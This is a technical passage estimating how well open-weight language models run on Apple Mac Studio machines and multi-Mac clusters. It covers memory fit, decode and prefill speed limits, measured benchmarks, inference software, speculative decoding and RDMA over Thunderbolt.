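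V4-Pro would run slowly on a single 512 GB Mac because only about 450 GB of its 864 GB would fit in memory, leaving nearly half on the drive. Each token uses 49 billion parameters, or about 26 GB of weights. If all weights are used equally often, nearly 13 GB of that has to come from the drive. Apple advertises the new Mac Studio's drive as up to twice as fast as the old one. At an assumed 15 GB/s, which is high for a single drive, each token would take at least 0.85 seconds. At the 4 GB/s that Ma and Patterson list for a flash card, it would take over three seconds. The M5 Ultra could read all 26 GB from memory in about 0.02 seconds.

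Programs can reduce the delay by keeping the most frequently used experts in memory. Reading a long prompt is still slow, because its tokens together need nearly every expert. The computer must therefore load all of the 414 GB that isn't in memory at least once, which takes about half a minute at 15 GB/s and almost two minutes at 4 GB/s.

An answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take between two and nine hours. A person with one important question might accept that. But a machine this slow adds almost nothing to a country's total inference capacity, so estimates of that total can leave out models that don't fit in memory.

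### How far the models lag behind the frontier

The best-known estimate for home hardware covers a single gaming card. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models that fit on an RTX 5090 matched the world's best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The researchers used the memory calculation to set a size limit of 28 billion parameters for the previous generation of cards and 40 billion for the RTX 5090. They collected scores for the best open-weight models under the limit and for the best models of any kind, fitted a trend line to each group, and measured the average gap between the lines in months.

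The lag was about seven months on GPQA Diamond and on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It was 6.3 months on an index of several tests, including those two, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for specific benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The longer lag on LM Arena is consistent with that warning, although voters also reward style.

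The estimate doesn't carry over directly to a large Mac. Epoch AI required every weight to fit on the card, which favored conventional models over mixture-of-experts models. A Mac with 256 or 512 GB of memory removes most of that restriction.

Epoch AI found that the largest open-weight models were an average of four months behind the leading closed models between January and May 2026, the same as Mozilla's figure. It used its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The lag grew to six months when the open model had to score higher outright. On average, the open models were eight points behind, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

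Other estimates vary mostly with the kind of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and puts open models 4 to 6 months behind on those with public questions but 8 to 10 months behind on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model for questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide to what an owner gets. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that the UK government's AI institute had found a lag of 4 to 7 months in cyber capabilities. In September, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at about 7 months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, and in October at 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities.

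Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, came closer than these averages suggest. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But Moonshot chose the benchmarks and ran many of the tests itself. K3 also did noticeably worse than Fable 5 on some of the hardest questions, scoring 43.5 against 53.3 on the HLE exam without tools.

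Even a model several months behind the best models can do harm. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

All of these figures describe the largest open models, which one Mac often can't run. At the end of May 2026, the leading open model on Epoch AI's index was Kimi K2.6, with 151.6 points. It ranked above GPT-5 from August 2025 but below Gemini 3 Pro from November, about six months behind the frontier. K2.6 belongs to Moonshot's trillion-parameter series, so it needs two Macs or compression to about three bits per weight. DeepSeek-V3.2, which fits on one 512 GB Mac at four bits, scored 146.5, slightly below OpenAI's o3 from April 2025. The owner of one large Mac was therefore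 about 6 to 13 months behind, depending on how much compression degraded K2.6. The scores have margins of error of several points, so this range is approximate.

### Whether models are outgrowing the machines

The largest open models have grown faster than the Mac's memory. In July 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters needed about 219 GB at four bits, more than the 192 GB in the largest Mac Studio. The 512 GB Mac Studio of March 2025 could hold DeepSeek-R1 on its own. Within months, Moonshot AI released the first models in its *Kimi-K2* (2025) series, with a trillion parameters, and Kimi K3 followed a year later with 2.8 trillion. From R1 to K3, the largest leading models grew more than fourfold in 18 months.

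Over the same period, the Mac's memory limit stayed at 512 GB. Apple stopped selling that configuration in March 2026, according to a news item alongside MacRumors' *M5 Ultra Chip Coming to Mac Studio in 2026* (2025), and brought it back only with the M5 Ultra. Other models of K3's size may follow. Tunguz (2026) reports that Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8, a 2.4-trillion-parameter model, three days after K3 appeared.

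Quantization will also help less in future. DeepSeek released R1 with eight-bit weights, so users could halve its size with little loss of quality. K3 already comes in four bits, so shrinking it further means using three or two bits, which reduces quality more.

But smaller models have improved quickly as well. On Epoch AI's index, a hosted version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 with 35 billion parameters scored 144.9 in February 2026. The May 2025 version of R1, with 19 times as many parameters, scored 142.2. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely (141.0 to 151.4 for Qwen and 139.2 to 148.2 for R1), so it's safer to call them equal. Even so, a level of ability that required a 512 GB Mac in spring 2025 required only about 19 GB of weights nine months later, which fits on a gaming card or a 32 GB Mac mini.

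DeepSeek's models show a weaker version of the same trend. Before fine-tuning, V4-Flash scores 68.3 on MMLU-Pro, while V3.2, which has more than twice as many parameters, scores 65.5. V3.2 still scores higher on some code and mathematics tests, such as BigCodeBench (63.9 to 56.8).

Some people expect this to continue. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a model as capable as GLM-5.2, one of the largest open models of mid-2026, will run on a single 32 GB card by late 2027, and he called the estimate conservative. He also said in the talk that he considers a current 27-billion-parameter Qwen model better than the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The forecast is one speaker's extrapolation, but its 18-month timeline is longer than the nine months Qwen 3.5 took to match R1 on the index.

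The best open models are outgrowing single machines, but any given level of ability becomes available on smaller machines in roughly 9 to 18 months. The number of machines that can run a model with a particular dangerous ability is likely to rise sharply within that time, because 32 GB computers are far more common than 512 GB ones. For staying close to the frontier, large machines matter more, increasingly in groups of two or four.

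These trends come from a period without a cap. Developers train open-weight models in data centers, so a cap that slowed training would probably also slow the improvement of models that fit on home computers.

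## Estimating how fast one machine answers

A model that fits in memory may still be too slow to be useful. An analyst can estimate decode and prefill speed from a few published figures, but both estimates are upper limits. Real machines often reach about half the limit in decode and much less in prefill.

### The decode ceiling

Because the chip reads all the active weights for every token, its speed for a single user can't exceed

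tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights.

DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and at four bits those parameters take up about 20 GB. The M3 Ultra reads 819 GB/s from memory, so it can write at most 41 tokens per second. The M5 Ultra reads 1,229 GB/s, which raises the limit to 61.

Measured speeds are much lower. iphonewalle's *Mac Studio With M3 Ultra Runs Massive DeepSeek R1 AI Model Locally* (2025) reports that the YouTuber Dave Lee's M3 Ultra ran R1 at 17 to 18 tokens per second. Hardware Corner, a website about hardware for local AI, gives 16.8 for R1 with a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, and 21 for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same size and design, with a prompt of 69 tokens. These speeds are 40 to 50 percent of the M3 Ultra's ceiling. If an M5 Ultra reached the same share of its own ceiling, it would run R1 at about 25 to 30 tokens per second.

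By the same calculation, mixture-of-experts models can run much faster than conventional, or dense, ones. At four bits, the largest Llama 3.1 takes 219 GB, and the chip reads all of it for every token, so even the M5 Ultra could generate at most 5.6 tokens per second. R1 has more parameters in total, but the chip reads less than a tenth as many bytes per token.

| Model | Read per token at about four bits | M3 Ultra ceiling | M5 Ultra ceiling | Measured on an M3 Ultra |
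|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (mixture of experts) | 7 GB | 117 tokens/s | 175 tokens/s | 35 tokens/s |
| DeepSeek-R1 (mixture of experts) | 20 GB | 41 | 61 | 17–18 |
| Llama, 70 billion (dense) | 38 GB | 22 | 33 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion (dense) | 219 GB | 3.7 | 5.6 | – |

The 70-billion-parameter result comes from *Silicon Showdown*, and the one for V4-Flash from MacStories. R1 runs faster than a dense model with about a tenth of its parameters. The measured speeds get closer to the ceiling as the model reads more per token, from 30 percent for V4-Flash to about 43 percent for R1 and 60 percent for the dense Llama. Some of the time per token must therefore go to work that doesn't shrink when the model reads fewer bytes.

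### Why machines fall short of the ceiling

File size explains part of the gap. The common four-bit version of R1 takes 404 GB, or 0.6 bytes per parameter, so the chip reads about 22 GB per token instead of 20. That lowers the M3 Ultra's ceiling to 37 tokens per second.

*Evaluating the Applicability of LLM Inference Optimizations on Apple Silicon* (Yemets, Yaroshevych and colleagues, 2026) reports two further losses. MLX read weights at about 80 percent of the memory's peak speed, and the chip lost more time between steps. To measure the second loss, the researchers ran 24 small matrix multiplications, first independently and then in a chain where each used the previous result. In the chain, the memory was partly idle while one multiplication finished and the next started, which reduced bandwidth by 40 percent on the M3 Ultra and 7 percent on the much smaller M2. A language model is a long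 chain of this kind, because each layer needs the output of the layer before it.

Together, these losses would bring the M3 Ultra down to 37 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 18 tokens per second, which is what Lee measured. The close match is partly luck, because the researchers used a small test matrix rather than R1 itself, and the two losses may overlap.

Larger chips lose more time between steps, so speed doesn't rise in proportion to bandwidth. An M4 Max has about twice the bandwidth of NVIDIA's GB10, but Tom's Hardware found that it generated only 1.5 times as many tokens per second with the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss model.

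A measurement from a similar machine is usually a better starting point than the ceiling, but it must be scaled by the right factor. Before the M5 Ultra came out, MacStories took the M3 Ultra's 35 tokens per second with V4-Flash, assumed a fourfold gain, and estimated over 120 for the new machine. Apple's factor of four applies to prefill, however. Bandwidth rose by only 50 percent, so the estimate for ordinary decode should have been about 52 tokens per second.

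### How long the machine takes to read a prompt

In prefill, the chip does about two operations per active parameter for each token of the prompt, so

prefill time = 2 × active parameters × prompt tokens ÷ arithmetic speed.

DeepSeek-V3 needs 74 billion operations per token, so the M3 Ultra, at 26 TFLOP/s, could read at most about 350 prompt tokens per second. This estimate is too high for very long prompts because it leaves out the work of comparing each token with all the earlier ones, which grows with the square of the prompt's length.

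Hardware Corner reports far lower prompt-processing speeds, between 58 and 82 tokens per second for V3 on an M3 Ultra. A 1,145-token prompt took 14 seconds, which is tolerable in a chat, but a 15,777-token prompt took 227 seconds, five times as long as the formula predicts.

Slow prompt reading was the M3 Ultra's main weakness for coding agents. These programs let a model work through a task on its own by reading files, running commands and feeding the results back to it, so the prompt can easily reach 100,000 tokens. At 69 tokens per second, V3's speed with the longest prompt, the M3 Ultra would take 24 minutes to read that many tokens before it wrote anything. Agents also spend much of their time reading prompts, which Tom's Hardware says is most of the work in AgentPerf-Local, a benchmark that replays recorded agent sessions.

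The M5 Ultra's Neural Accelerators address this weakness. At 110 to 140 TFLOP/s, the chip's theoretical prefill limit for V3 is 1,500 to 1,900 tokens per second. Apple promises a fourfold gain in prefill speed, which would cut the 24 minutes to six.

Software may take a while to make full use of the accelerators. In *A New Toy*, the developer SomeOddCodeGuy reports that an M5 Max laptop read a 4,654-token prompt at about 1,450 tokens per second in llama.cpp. The model was a Qwen 3.5 with 3 billion active parameters, so the chip did about 9 TFLOP/s, roughly a seventh of its estimated peak. The developer believed that llama.cpp hadn't fully adapted to the new hardware yet.

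### How much the software matters

Rajesh, Jodhpurkar and colleagues compared five inference programs on an M2 Ultra with 192 GB of memory (*Production-Grade Local LLM Inference on Apple Silicon*, 2025). They mainly used a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and ran prompts of 1,000 to 100,000 tokens ten times each.

| Program | Decode speed | Behavior with long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| MLX | about 230 tokens/s | stable, but keeps only the latest 4,000 tokens by default |
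| MLC-LLM | about 190 | handles up to 128,000 tokens |
| llama.cpp | about 150 | falls to about 1.2 tokens/s at 32,000 |
| Ollama | 20–40 | slows sharply beyond 32,000 |
| PyTorch MPS | 7–9 | often runs out of memory |

MLX generated text fastest, while MLC-LLM usually produced its first token sooner for prompts of up to about 16,000 tokens. The two also led most of the other comparisons, but neither scheduled simultaneous requests from several people as well as data-center software.

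Some of the speeds that Rajesh and colleagues report look unreliable. At 16 bits, a 3-billion-parameter model takes about 6 GB, so the M2 Ultra's 800 GB/s allows at most 133 tokens per second for one ordinary request, but they report about 190 for MLC-LLM at that precision. They also say in one place that Ollama takes more than 50 seconds to start answering a 100,000-token prompt, and in another that it takes 2.1 seconds. Ollama is built around llama.cpp, so it's odd that it ran at a fraction of llama.cpp's speed. The study is more useful as evidence that a poor choice of program can waste most of a machine's speed than as a source of exact numbers.

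The choice seems to matter less with very large models. KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, reports that an M3 Ultra went from 15.8 to 19.2 tokens per second when the tester switched from llama.cpp's file format to MLX's. In the same test, DeepSeek-V3 ran at 19.7 tokens per second, in line with Hardware Corner's result.

Yemets and colleagues tested whether the standard methods for speeding up inference, mostly developed for NVIDIA servers, still help on a Mac. The most dependable method was keeping the KV cache between turns of a conversation, so that the machine processes only the new text. This cut the total time of the third turn by 33 percent and of the ninth by 57 percent. It especially helps agents, because each step's prompt repeats nearly all of the previous one.

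Deleting less important entries from the cache made a small model up to 1.75 times as fast on Apple machines but hardly helped on an NVIDIA RTX 4090 gaming card. The researchers didn't check how much the deletions hurt the answers. Their simpler routine for fetching experts made a mixture-of-experts model 3 to 12 percent faster on all four Macs tested. Another technique, borrowed from NVIDIA software, increased speed by up to 20 percent on an M4 Pro but reduced it by 3 percent on an M2.

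### Speculative decoding and multi-token prediction

Speculative decoding can produce several tokens from each read of the large model's weights. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects and adds one of its own, so the method needn't reduce the quality of the text. Checking several tokens together uses arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle during decode.

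The method pays off only if a round of drafting and checking takes less time than writing the same tokens one by one:

speedup = tokens gained per round × time for one ordinary token ÷ time for the round.

Developers of these methods have reported speedups of two to six times on NVIDIA servers. Yemets and colleagues tried six versions on an M2 Pro and an M3 Ultra, using 100 chat prompts and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model at four bits. All six slowed decoding, by 9 to 62 percent on the M3 Ultra. One method, DFlash, produced about 3.6 tokens per round, but decoding fell from 157 to 60 tokens per second because each round took as long as about nine ordinary tokens.

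Checking drafted tokens was slow on these Macs. An RTX 4090 takes only 5 to 12 percent longer to run eight tokens through a layer's weights than to run one, while MLX on the Macs took about five times as long for eight as for one. Some of the slowdown comes from the software, because the researchers' own routine reduced the factor to between 4.1 and 4.5. With an 8-billion-parameter model, that improvement turned speculative decoding from break-even into a 13 percent gain.

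These results probably understate what an M5 Ultra can gain. None of the Macs in the study had Neural Accelerators, which speed up multiplication for several tokens at once. The test model was also small, so an ordinary token already took little time, which left little to save. A few other setups did gain speed, including one on an M3 Pro that finished its answers 15 percent faster.

Many new models have a small extra part trained to predict tokens beyond the next one, a technique called multi-token prediction (MTP), so they can draft tokens without a separate draft model. A mixture-of-experts model gains less from this than a dense one, because each drafted token may need different experts, and the chip has to read all of those experts to check the draft.

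RigBase's *Apple M5 Ultra 80-core 256GB (oMLX oQ4h + MTP)* (2026) allows a rough estimate of the gain from multi-token prediction (MTP). RigBase collects speed measurements from owners of home machines, and these were made with Hy4 Flash, a model from the Chinese company Tencent. Without MTP, an M3 Ultra wrote 28 tokens per second after a 1,000-token prompt. The M5 Ultra's extra bandwidth alone would raise that to about 43. With MTP, the M5 Ultra wrote 42 tokens per second after 1,000 tokens, 49 after 4,000 and 74 after 8,000. MTP therefore increased speed by an estimated 0 to 75 percent. The gain depends on the text, since predictable passages such as routine code are easier to draft.

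### Independent tests of the M5 Ultra

*Mac Studio M5 Ultra vs M3 Ultra* (Lawton 2026), published in September by the Hong Kong site unwire.hk, compared the two machines with 256 GB of memory each. The M5 Ultra had the smaller of its two GPU options (64 cores rather than 80). It was 42 percent faster than the M3 Ultra on a dense Qwen 3.8 model with 27 billion parameters. On Qwen 3.8 Flash-Next, a mixture-of-experts model with 125 billion parameters that took up 109 GB, it was 66 percent faster and reached 114 tokens per second.

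The dense model gained a little less than the 50 percent increase in bandwidth, as expected. The larger model gained more, so bandwidth can't fully explain its improvement, and Lawton also warns against crediting the memory alone. MTP may account for the difference. The name of the program Lawton used, MTPLX, suggests that it relies on MTP, and the accelerators would make checking drafts faster.

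Owners published more detailed results from tests with the program oMLX in late November and on 1 December. The table combines the Hy4 Flash test with RigBase's *Apple M5 Ultra 64-core 256GB (oMLX oQ2e + MTP)* (2026), on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and RigBase's *Apple M5 Ultra 64-core 256GB (oMLX oQ6e + MTP)* (2026), on Flash-Next. All three tests used MTP.

| Model and precision | GPU cores | Prompt tokens | Prefill (tokens/s) | Decode (tokens/s) | Wait for first token |
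|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Flash, 4-bit | 80 | 16,000 | 2,717 | 69.8 | 6 s |
| | | 64,000 | 2,674 | 55.5 | 25 s |
| | | 200,000 | 2,562 | 54.2 | 78 s |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, probably about 2-bit | 64 | 1,000 | 466 | 28.3 | 2 s |
| | | 32,000 | 1,778 | 113.9 | 18 s |
| | | 200,000 | 1,968 | 93.2 | 102 s |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash-Next, 6-bit | 64 | 128,000 | about 4,100 | 96.5 | about 32 s (calculated) |

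RigBase checks these figures against the owners' published results but doesn't repeat the tests. Each result also comes from a single session, and DeepSeek's decode speed was 108 tokens per second after 4,000 tokens, 51 after 8,000 and 80 after 16,000. RigBase attributes this variation to how many drafted tokens the model accepts. Models of this size decode at roughly 50 to 100 tokens per second with prompts of 16,000 tokens or more.

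The improvement in prefill is much larger than Apple's factor of four. The M5 Ultra processed 128,000 tokens with V4.1 Flash at 2,051 tokens per second, nearly 30 times the M3 Ultra's 69 with DeepSeek-V3. If V4.1 Flash has 13 billion active parameters, like V4-Flash, it needs about a third as much arithmetic per token as V3. The smaller model and faster chip would together explain a factor of about 11. Better software and more efficient model designs probably explain the rest. For instance, the Flash-Next test did part of its prefill arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the accelerators process faster.

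In *M5 Ultra Mac Studio Review*, Viticci (2026) reports that in everyday use, agents began responding sooner on the M5 Ultra than on an M3 Ultra and stayed fast as sessions grew longer. Viticci switched two personal assistants to a local Flash-Next model, although an RTX 5090 was still faster with models that fit in its memory.

These tests all used 256 GB machines. The estimate of 25 to 30 tokens per second without MTP for R1-sized models on a 512 GB M5 Ultra is still an extrapolation from the M3 Ultra.

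### How speed falls as the text grows

Decode slows down in a long conversation because the chip has to read the KV cache as well as the weights for every token. A better version of the ceiling is therefore

time per token = (bytes of active weights + bytes of cache) ÷ memory bandwidth.

A test of the M5 Max fits this well. Hardware Corner's *Apple M5 Max for Local LLMs* (2026) ran Qwen3-Coder-Next at eight bits and measured 79 tokens per second with 4,000 tokens of text, 69 with 32,000 and 48 with 64,000. Memory use grew by 5.5 GB between the shortest text and the longest. The M5 Max needs about 9 milliseconds to read that much memory, which is close to the measured increase of 8 milliseconds per token.

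DeepSeek-V3 slowed down much more on the M3 Ultra, from 21 tokens per second to 5.8 with about 16,000 tokens of context. V3's compressed cache should take only about 1 GB at that length, but Hardware Corner reports that memory use peaked at 466 GB, roughly 60 GB more than a four-bit copy of the weights. MLX was probably storing the keys and values uncompressed at the time. Reading an extra 60 GB per token would take at least 73 milliseconds, which would account for more than half of the added delay. If so, the slowdown came mostly from immature software rather than a limit of the hardware.

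Newer models handle long contexts better. Hy4 Flash's decode speed fell by 22 percent as its context grew from 16,000 to 200,000 tokens, while its memory use grew by only 3.4 GB.

### Tokens per day

People read about five tokens per second, so even R1 on an M3 Ultra generates text faster than its owner can read it. With reasoning models, however, the owner has to wait for the intermediate steps. Some of these models average 20,000 tokens per answer. An M3 Ultra running R1 would take 19 minutes to generate that many, and an M5 Ultra running Hy4 Flash at 54 tokens per second would take about six.

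Someone who asks 30 questions a day and gets a 2,000-token reply to each uses 60,000 tokens, which an M5 Ultra generates in less than 20 minutes. Long reasoning for every question raises the total to 600,000 tokens and about three hours, which still leaves the machine idle for most of the day.

An agent can keep the machine busy 24 hours a day. Suppose that at each step it reads 5,000 new tokens, such as a file or the output of a command, and writes 500. At Hy4 Flash's speeds for a 200,000-token prompt, reading takes about 2 seconds and writing about 9, so the agent completes roughly 7,700 steps a day. The next table compares this with two less favorable cases. It leaves out the time the agent spends waiting for other programs to run.

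| Setup | Time per step | Steps per day | Tokens written per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| M5 Ultra, Hy4 Flash, keeps its cache | 11 s | 7,700 | 3.9 million |
| M5 Ultra, Hy4 Flash, reads a 100,000-token prompt again at each step | 48 s | 1,800 | 0.9 million |
| M3 Ultra, DeepSeek-V3, keeps its cache | 158 s | 550 | 0.3 million |

The M3 Ultra row uses the 2025 measurements at about 16,000 tokens, so it reflects older software and a model with more active parameters, as well as a slower chip. With V4.1 Flash at its 200,000-token speeds, the M5 Ultra would write about 5.5 million tokens a day. A reasonable estimate is therefore that one busy agent on an M5 Ultra writes 1 to 6 million tokens a day and reads up to ten times as many new ones. Several agents sharing the machine could produce more through batching.

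Electricity is cheap enough to run an agent all day. The M3 Ultra draws at most 270 watts, so a full day uses up to 6.5 kWh, which costs roughly a dollar at typical American prices. Lawton found that the M5 Ultra draws only slightly more.

A machine running an agent that keeps its cache generates about 65 times as many tokens per day as the same machine answering a person's 30 short questions. An estimate of how much home computers add to a country's inference capacity therefore depends heavily on how many of them run agents.

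## Joining several machines to run one model

The largest open-weight models don't fit on one desktop computer, so running them at home requires dividing them between several. Adding machines increases memory much more than speed. In the most detailed independent test so far, four Macs ran a model about 1.6 times as fast as one, although Apple claims a threefold speedup.

### Two ways to split a model

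Pipeline parallelism gives each machine a consecutive block of the model's layers. Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026) describes the simplest case, in which one Mac Studio runs the first half of the layers and sends its output to a second Mac, which runs the rest. This setup requires very little new code.

Pipeline parallelism adds memory but no speed for a single user. Each token still passes through every layer in turn, and the next token can't start until the last machine has finished. With four machines, three are always waiting. When there are several users, the first machine can start on a second request while the others work on the first, which raises total output but not the speed each user gets.

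Tensor parallelism splits every layer instead. With four machines, each holds a quarter of every layer's weights, and all four read at the same time, so reading takes a quarter as long. But each machine then has only part of the layer's result, so the machines have to combine their parts before continuing. They usually do this twice per layer, once after attention, the step that uses information from earlier text, and once after the step that contains the experts.

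### Why delay matters more than cable speed

These exchanges cost time on every token:

time lost per token = layers × exchanges per layer × delay per exchange.

Muse Spark Open, a mixture-of-experts model that Meta released in October 2026, is a good example because Apple has tested it on clusters. It has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active. It has 62 layers (Fernandez, *Muse Spark Open*, 2026), and the machines exchange results twice per layer, or 124 times per token. Geerling reports that a message between two Macs used to take about 300 microseconds and now takes less than 50. Cutting the message time from 300 to 50 microseconds reduces the total for 124 exchanges from about 37 milliseconds to about 6.

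Whether the exchange time is significant depends on how much reading time the cluster saves. At four bits the model takes up 493 GB, or about 0.6 bytes per parameter, so the chips read about 25 GB per token. One M5 Ultra would need 21 milliseconds to read that much if it could hold the model, and four would need 5 milliseconds. The table adds the exchange time and gives the resulting maximum speed.

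| Setup | Reading weights | Exchanges | Highest possible speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One M5 Ultra (hypothetical) | 21 ms | none | 48 tokens/s |
| Four, 300 µs delay | 5 ms | 37 ms | 24 tokens/s |
| Four, 50 µs delay | 5 ms | 6 ms | 88 tokens/s |
| Four, 10 µs delay | 5 ms | 1 ms | 156 tokens/s |

With the old delay, four machines would be slower than one. (Over the internet, where a message takes tens of milliseconds, each token would take seconds.)

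A faster cable would hardly speed up decode. A model of this size sends perhaps 7,000 numbers at each exchange, or 14 KB at 16 bits each. Geerling puts a Thunderbolt 5 link's real speed at 50 to 60 billion bits per second, and at that rate 14 KB takes about 2 microseconds. The 124 messages for each token take about a quarter of a millisecond, so doubling the cable's speed would save about an eighth of a millisecond per token.

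The cable's speed matters when the model reads a long prompt (prefill), because the machines exchange results for the whole prompt at once. With 8,192 tokens, each message grows to 117 MB, and sending all 124 messages takes about two seconds, compared with the 2.5 to 3.1 seconds that two M5 Ultras would need for the arithmetic at their estimated peak.

### What RDMA over Thunderbolt changed

Apple reduced the delay in December 2025 with macOS 26.2, which added remote direct memory access (RDMA) over Thunderbolt. Until then, Macs treated a Thunderbolt cable between them like a fast Ethernet cable, and every message went through the operating system's network software. RDMA bypasses that software, and the Thunderbolt hardware copies incoming data straight into memory the program has set aside. Apple's *TN3205*, a technical note for developers, says the feature works on any Apple silicon Mac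 with Thunderbolt 5. To turn it on, the owner has to start each Mac in recovery mode and type a command.

The Macs don't have to be the same model. An Apple engineer says in the Apple developer forum thread *Different architecture M-chip connected over RDMA for inference* that an M5 Pro laptop and an M3 Ultra Mac Studio should work together.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) claims that two Mac Studios "behave like one supercomputer with a terabyte of unified memory". That is misleading. According to the technical note, Apple supports only sending and receiving, so one Mac can't access another's memory unless a program on the other Mac takes part in the transfer. The cable is also far too slow for fetching weights. Reading 25 GB for each token would take 3.6 seconds over the cable, about 175 times as long as from the M5 Ultra's own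 memory. Each machine therefore has to keep its share of the weights in its own memory and pass on only results.

The delay may be well under 50 microseconds. Hellas' *Bonus Round I* describes a May 2026 experiment that connected a MacBook to a small Linux computer using a homemade Linux driver. Round trips took about 10 microseconds for small messages but about 60 for 16 KB messages, which are closer to the size that decode needs. The Linux driver allowed very little data in transit at once, so two Macs might do better.

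Two programs use the new feature. MLX splits the layers and handles the exchanges between machines. EXO, a free program from EXO Labs that builds on MLX, does the setup. It finds the connected machines, measures each one's arithmetic speed, memory and network, and decides which part of the model goes on each. In *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster*, Weinbach (2025) describes the whole procedure as connecting the Macs, opening EXO on each of them and downloading a model.

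### Geerling's test of four M3 Ultras

In December 2025, Apple lent Geerling, a YouTuber who builds small computer clusters, four M3 Ultra Mac Studios. Two had 512 GB of memory and cost $11,699 each, and the other two had 256 GB and cost $8,099 each. Together they had 1.5 TB of memory and cost just under $40,000. Geerling ran three large models with EXO, which used RDMA, and with llama.cpp, which didn't support it and gave each Mac a block of layers. AppleInsider lists the speeds, in tokens per second:

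| Model | Program | One Mac | Two Macs | Four Macs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | EXO | 19.5 | 26.2 | 31.9 |
| | llama.cpp | 20.4 | 17.2 | 15.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 671 billion | EXO | 21.1 | 27.8 | 32.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, 1 trillion | EXO | too large | 21.6 | 28.3 |
| | llama.cpp | too large | 18.5 | – |

Going from one Mac to four slowed Qwen3 by a quarter with llama.cpp but sped it up by 64 percent with EXO. Pipeline parallelism needs only a few messages per token, which should add about a millisecond even without RDMA. But llama.cpp took 17 milliseconds longer per token on four Macs than on one, so most of the slowdown probably came from the program rather than the cables. Adding Macs didn't always slow llama.cpp, which ran DeepSeek-V3.1 slightly faster on two than on one.

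EXO's results follow a simple pattern. Suppose that each token involves some work that the machines can share and some that they can't:

time per token = shareable time ÷ number of machines + fixed time.

For Qwen3, the speeds on one and two Macs imply 26 milliseconds of shareable time and 25 of fixed time per token. The formula then predicts 31.6 tokens per second on four Macs, almost exactly what Geerling measured. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the shareable and fixed times are 23 and 25 milliseconds, and the formula predicts 33.0 tokens per second, while the measured speed was 32.5. If the pattern held for larger clusters, eight M3 Ultras would reach only 35 or 36 tokens per second, and adding more would never raise the speed above about 41.

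The exchanges explain only part of the fixed time. DeepSeek-V3.1 has 61 layers, so its exchanges take 6 milliseconds at 50 microseconds each. Much of the rest is probably the idle time between steps that Yemets and colleagues measured on single Macs. Adding machines can't reduce that idle time.

Weinbach tested an identical set of four Macs and got about 25 tokens per second from Kimi K2 Thinking, after a wait of about two seconds for the first token. Without RDMA, the speed was only 5 tokens per second. RDMA therefore saved 160 milliseconds per token, or 1.3 milliseconds for each of about 122 exchanges. That is five times what Geerling's figures for the delay would suggest. One exchange among four machines can take several messages, which may explain some of the discrepancy. The cluster drew less than 450 watts at its peak, or about 110 per Mac, which also suggests the chips spent much of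 their time waiting.

The software was unreliable. Geerling was using prerelease versions and repeatedly had to restart the whole cluster when EXO failed. A scientific benchmark that ran over Thunderbolt without RDMA crashed both Macs within a minute or two. Five months later, Hellas also had frequent freezes, although the homemade driver at the other end of the cable may have caused them.

### Apple's test of Muse Spark Open

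Apple published its own cluster test of Muse Spark Open on the day Meta released the model. The four-bit weights would nearly fill the memory of one 512 GB Mac and leave too little room for working data, so the model needs at least two Macs. Apple tested pipeline parallelism on two M5 Ultras and tensor parallelism on both two and four.

The four Macs generated 36.73 tokens per second with 8,192 tokens of context, according to KMUG's Korean report *맥 스튜디오 4대로 8,160억 매개변수 AI 모델 구동…초당 36토큰 넘어* (2026). KMUG adds that going from two Macs to four greatly improved both this speed and the wait for the first token. Voorhees (2026), in *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an Over 800 Billion Parameter Model*, reports that splitting the model shortened the wait by a factor of up to 1.8 with very long prompts. No single Mac can hold the model, so this factor must come from comparing two clusters, most likely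 one of two Macs and one of four.

At 36.73 tokens per second, each token takes 27 milliseconds. Reading the weights takes only 5 of those, which leaves about 22 for everything else, close to the fixed time in Geerling's test. The M5 Ultra's higher bandwidth can't reduce those 22 milliseconds much. Better software might, and Apple's result is probably not the best the hardware can do.

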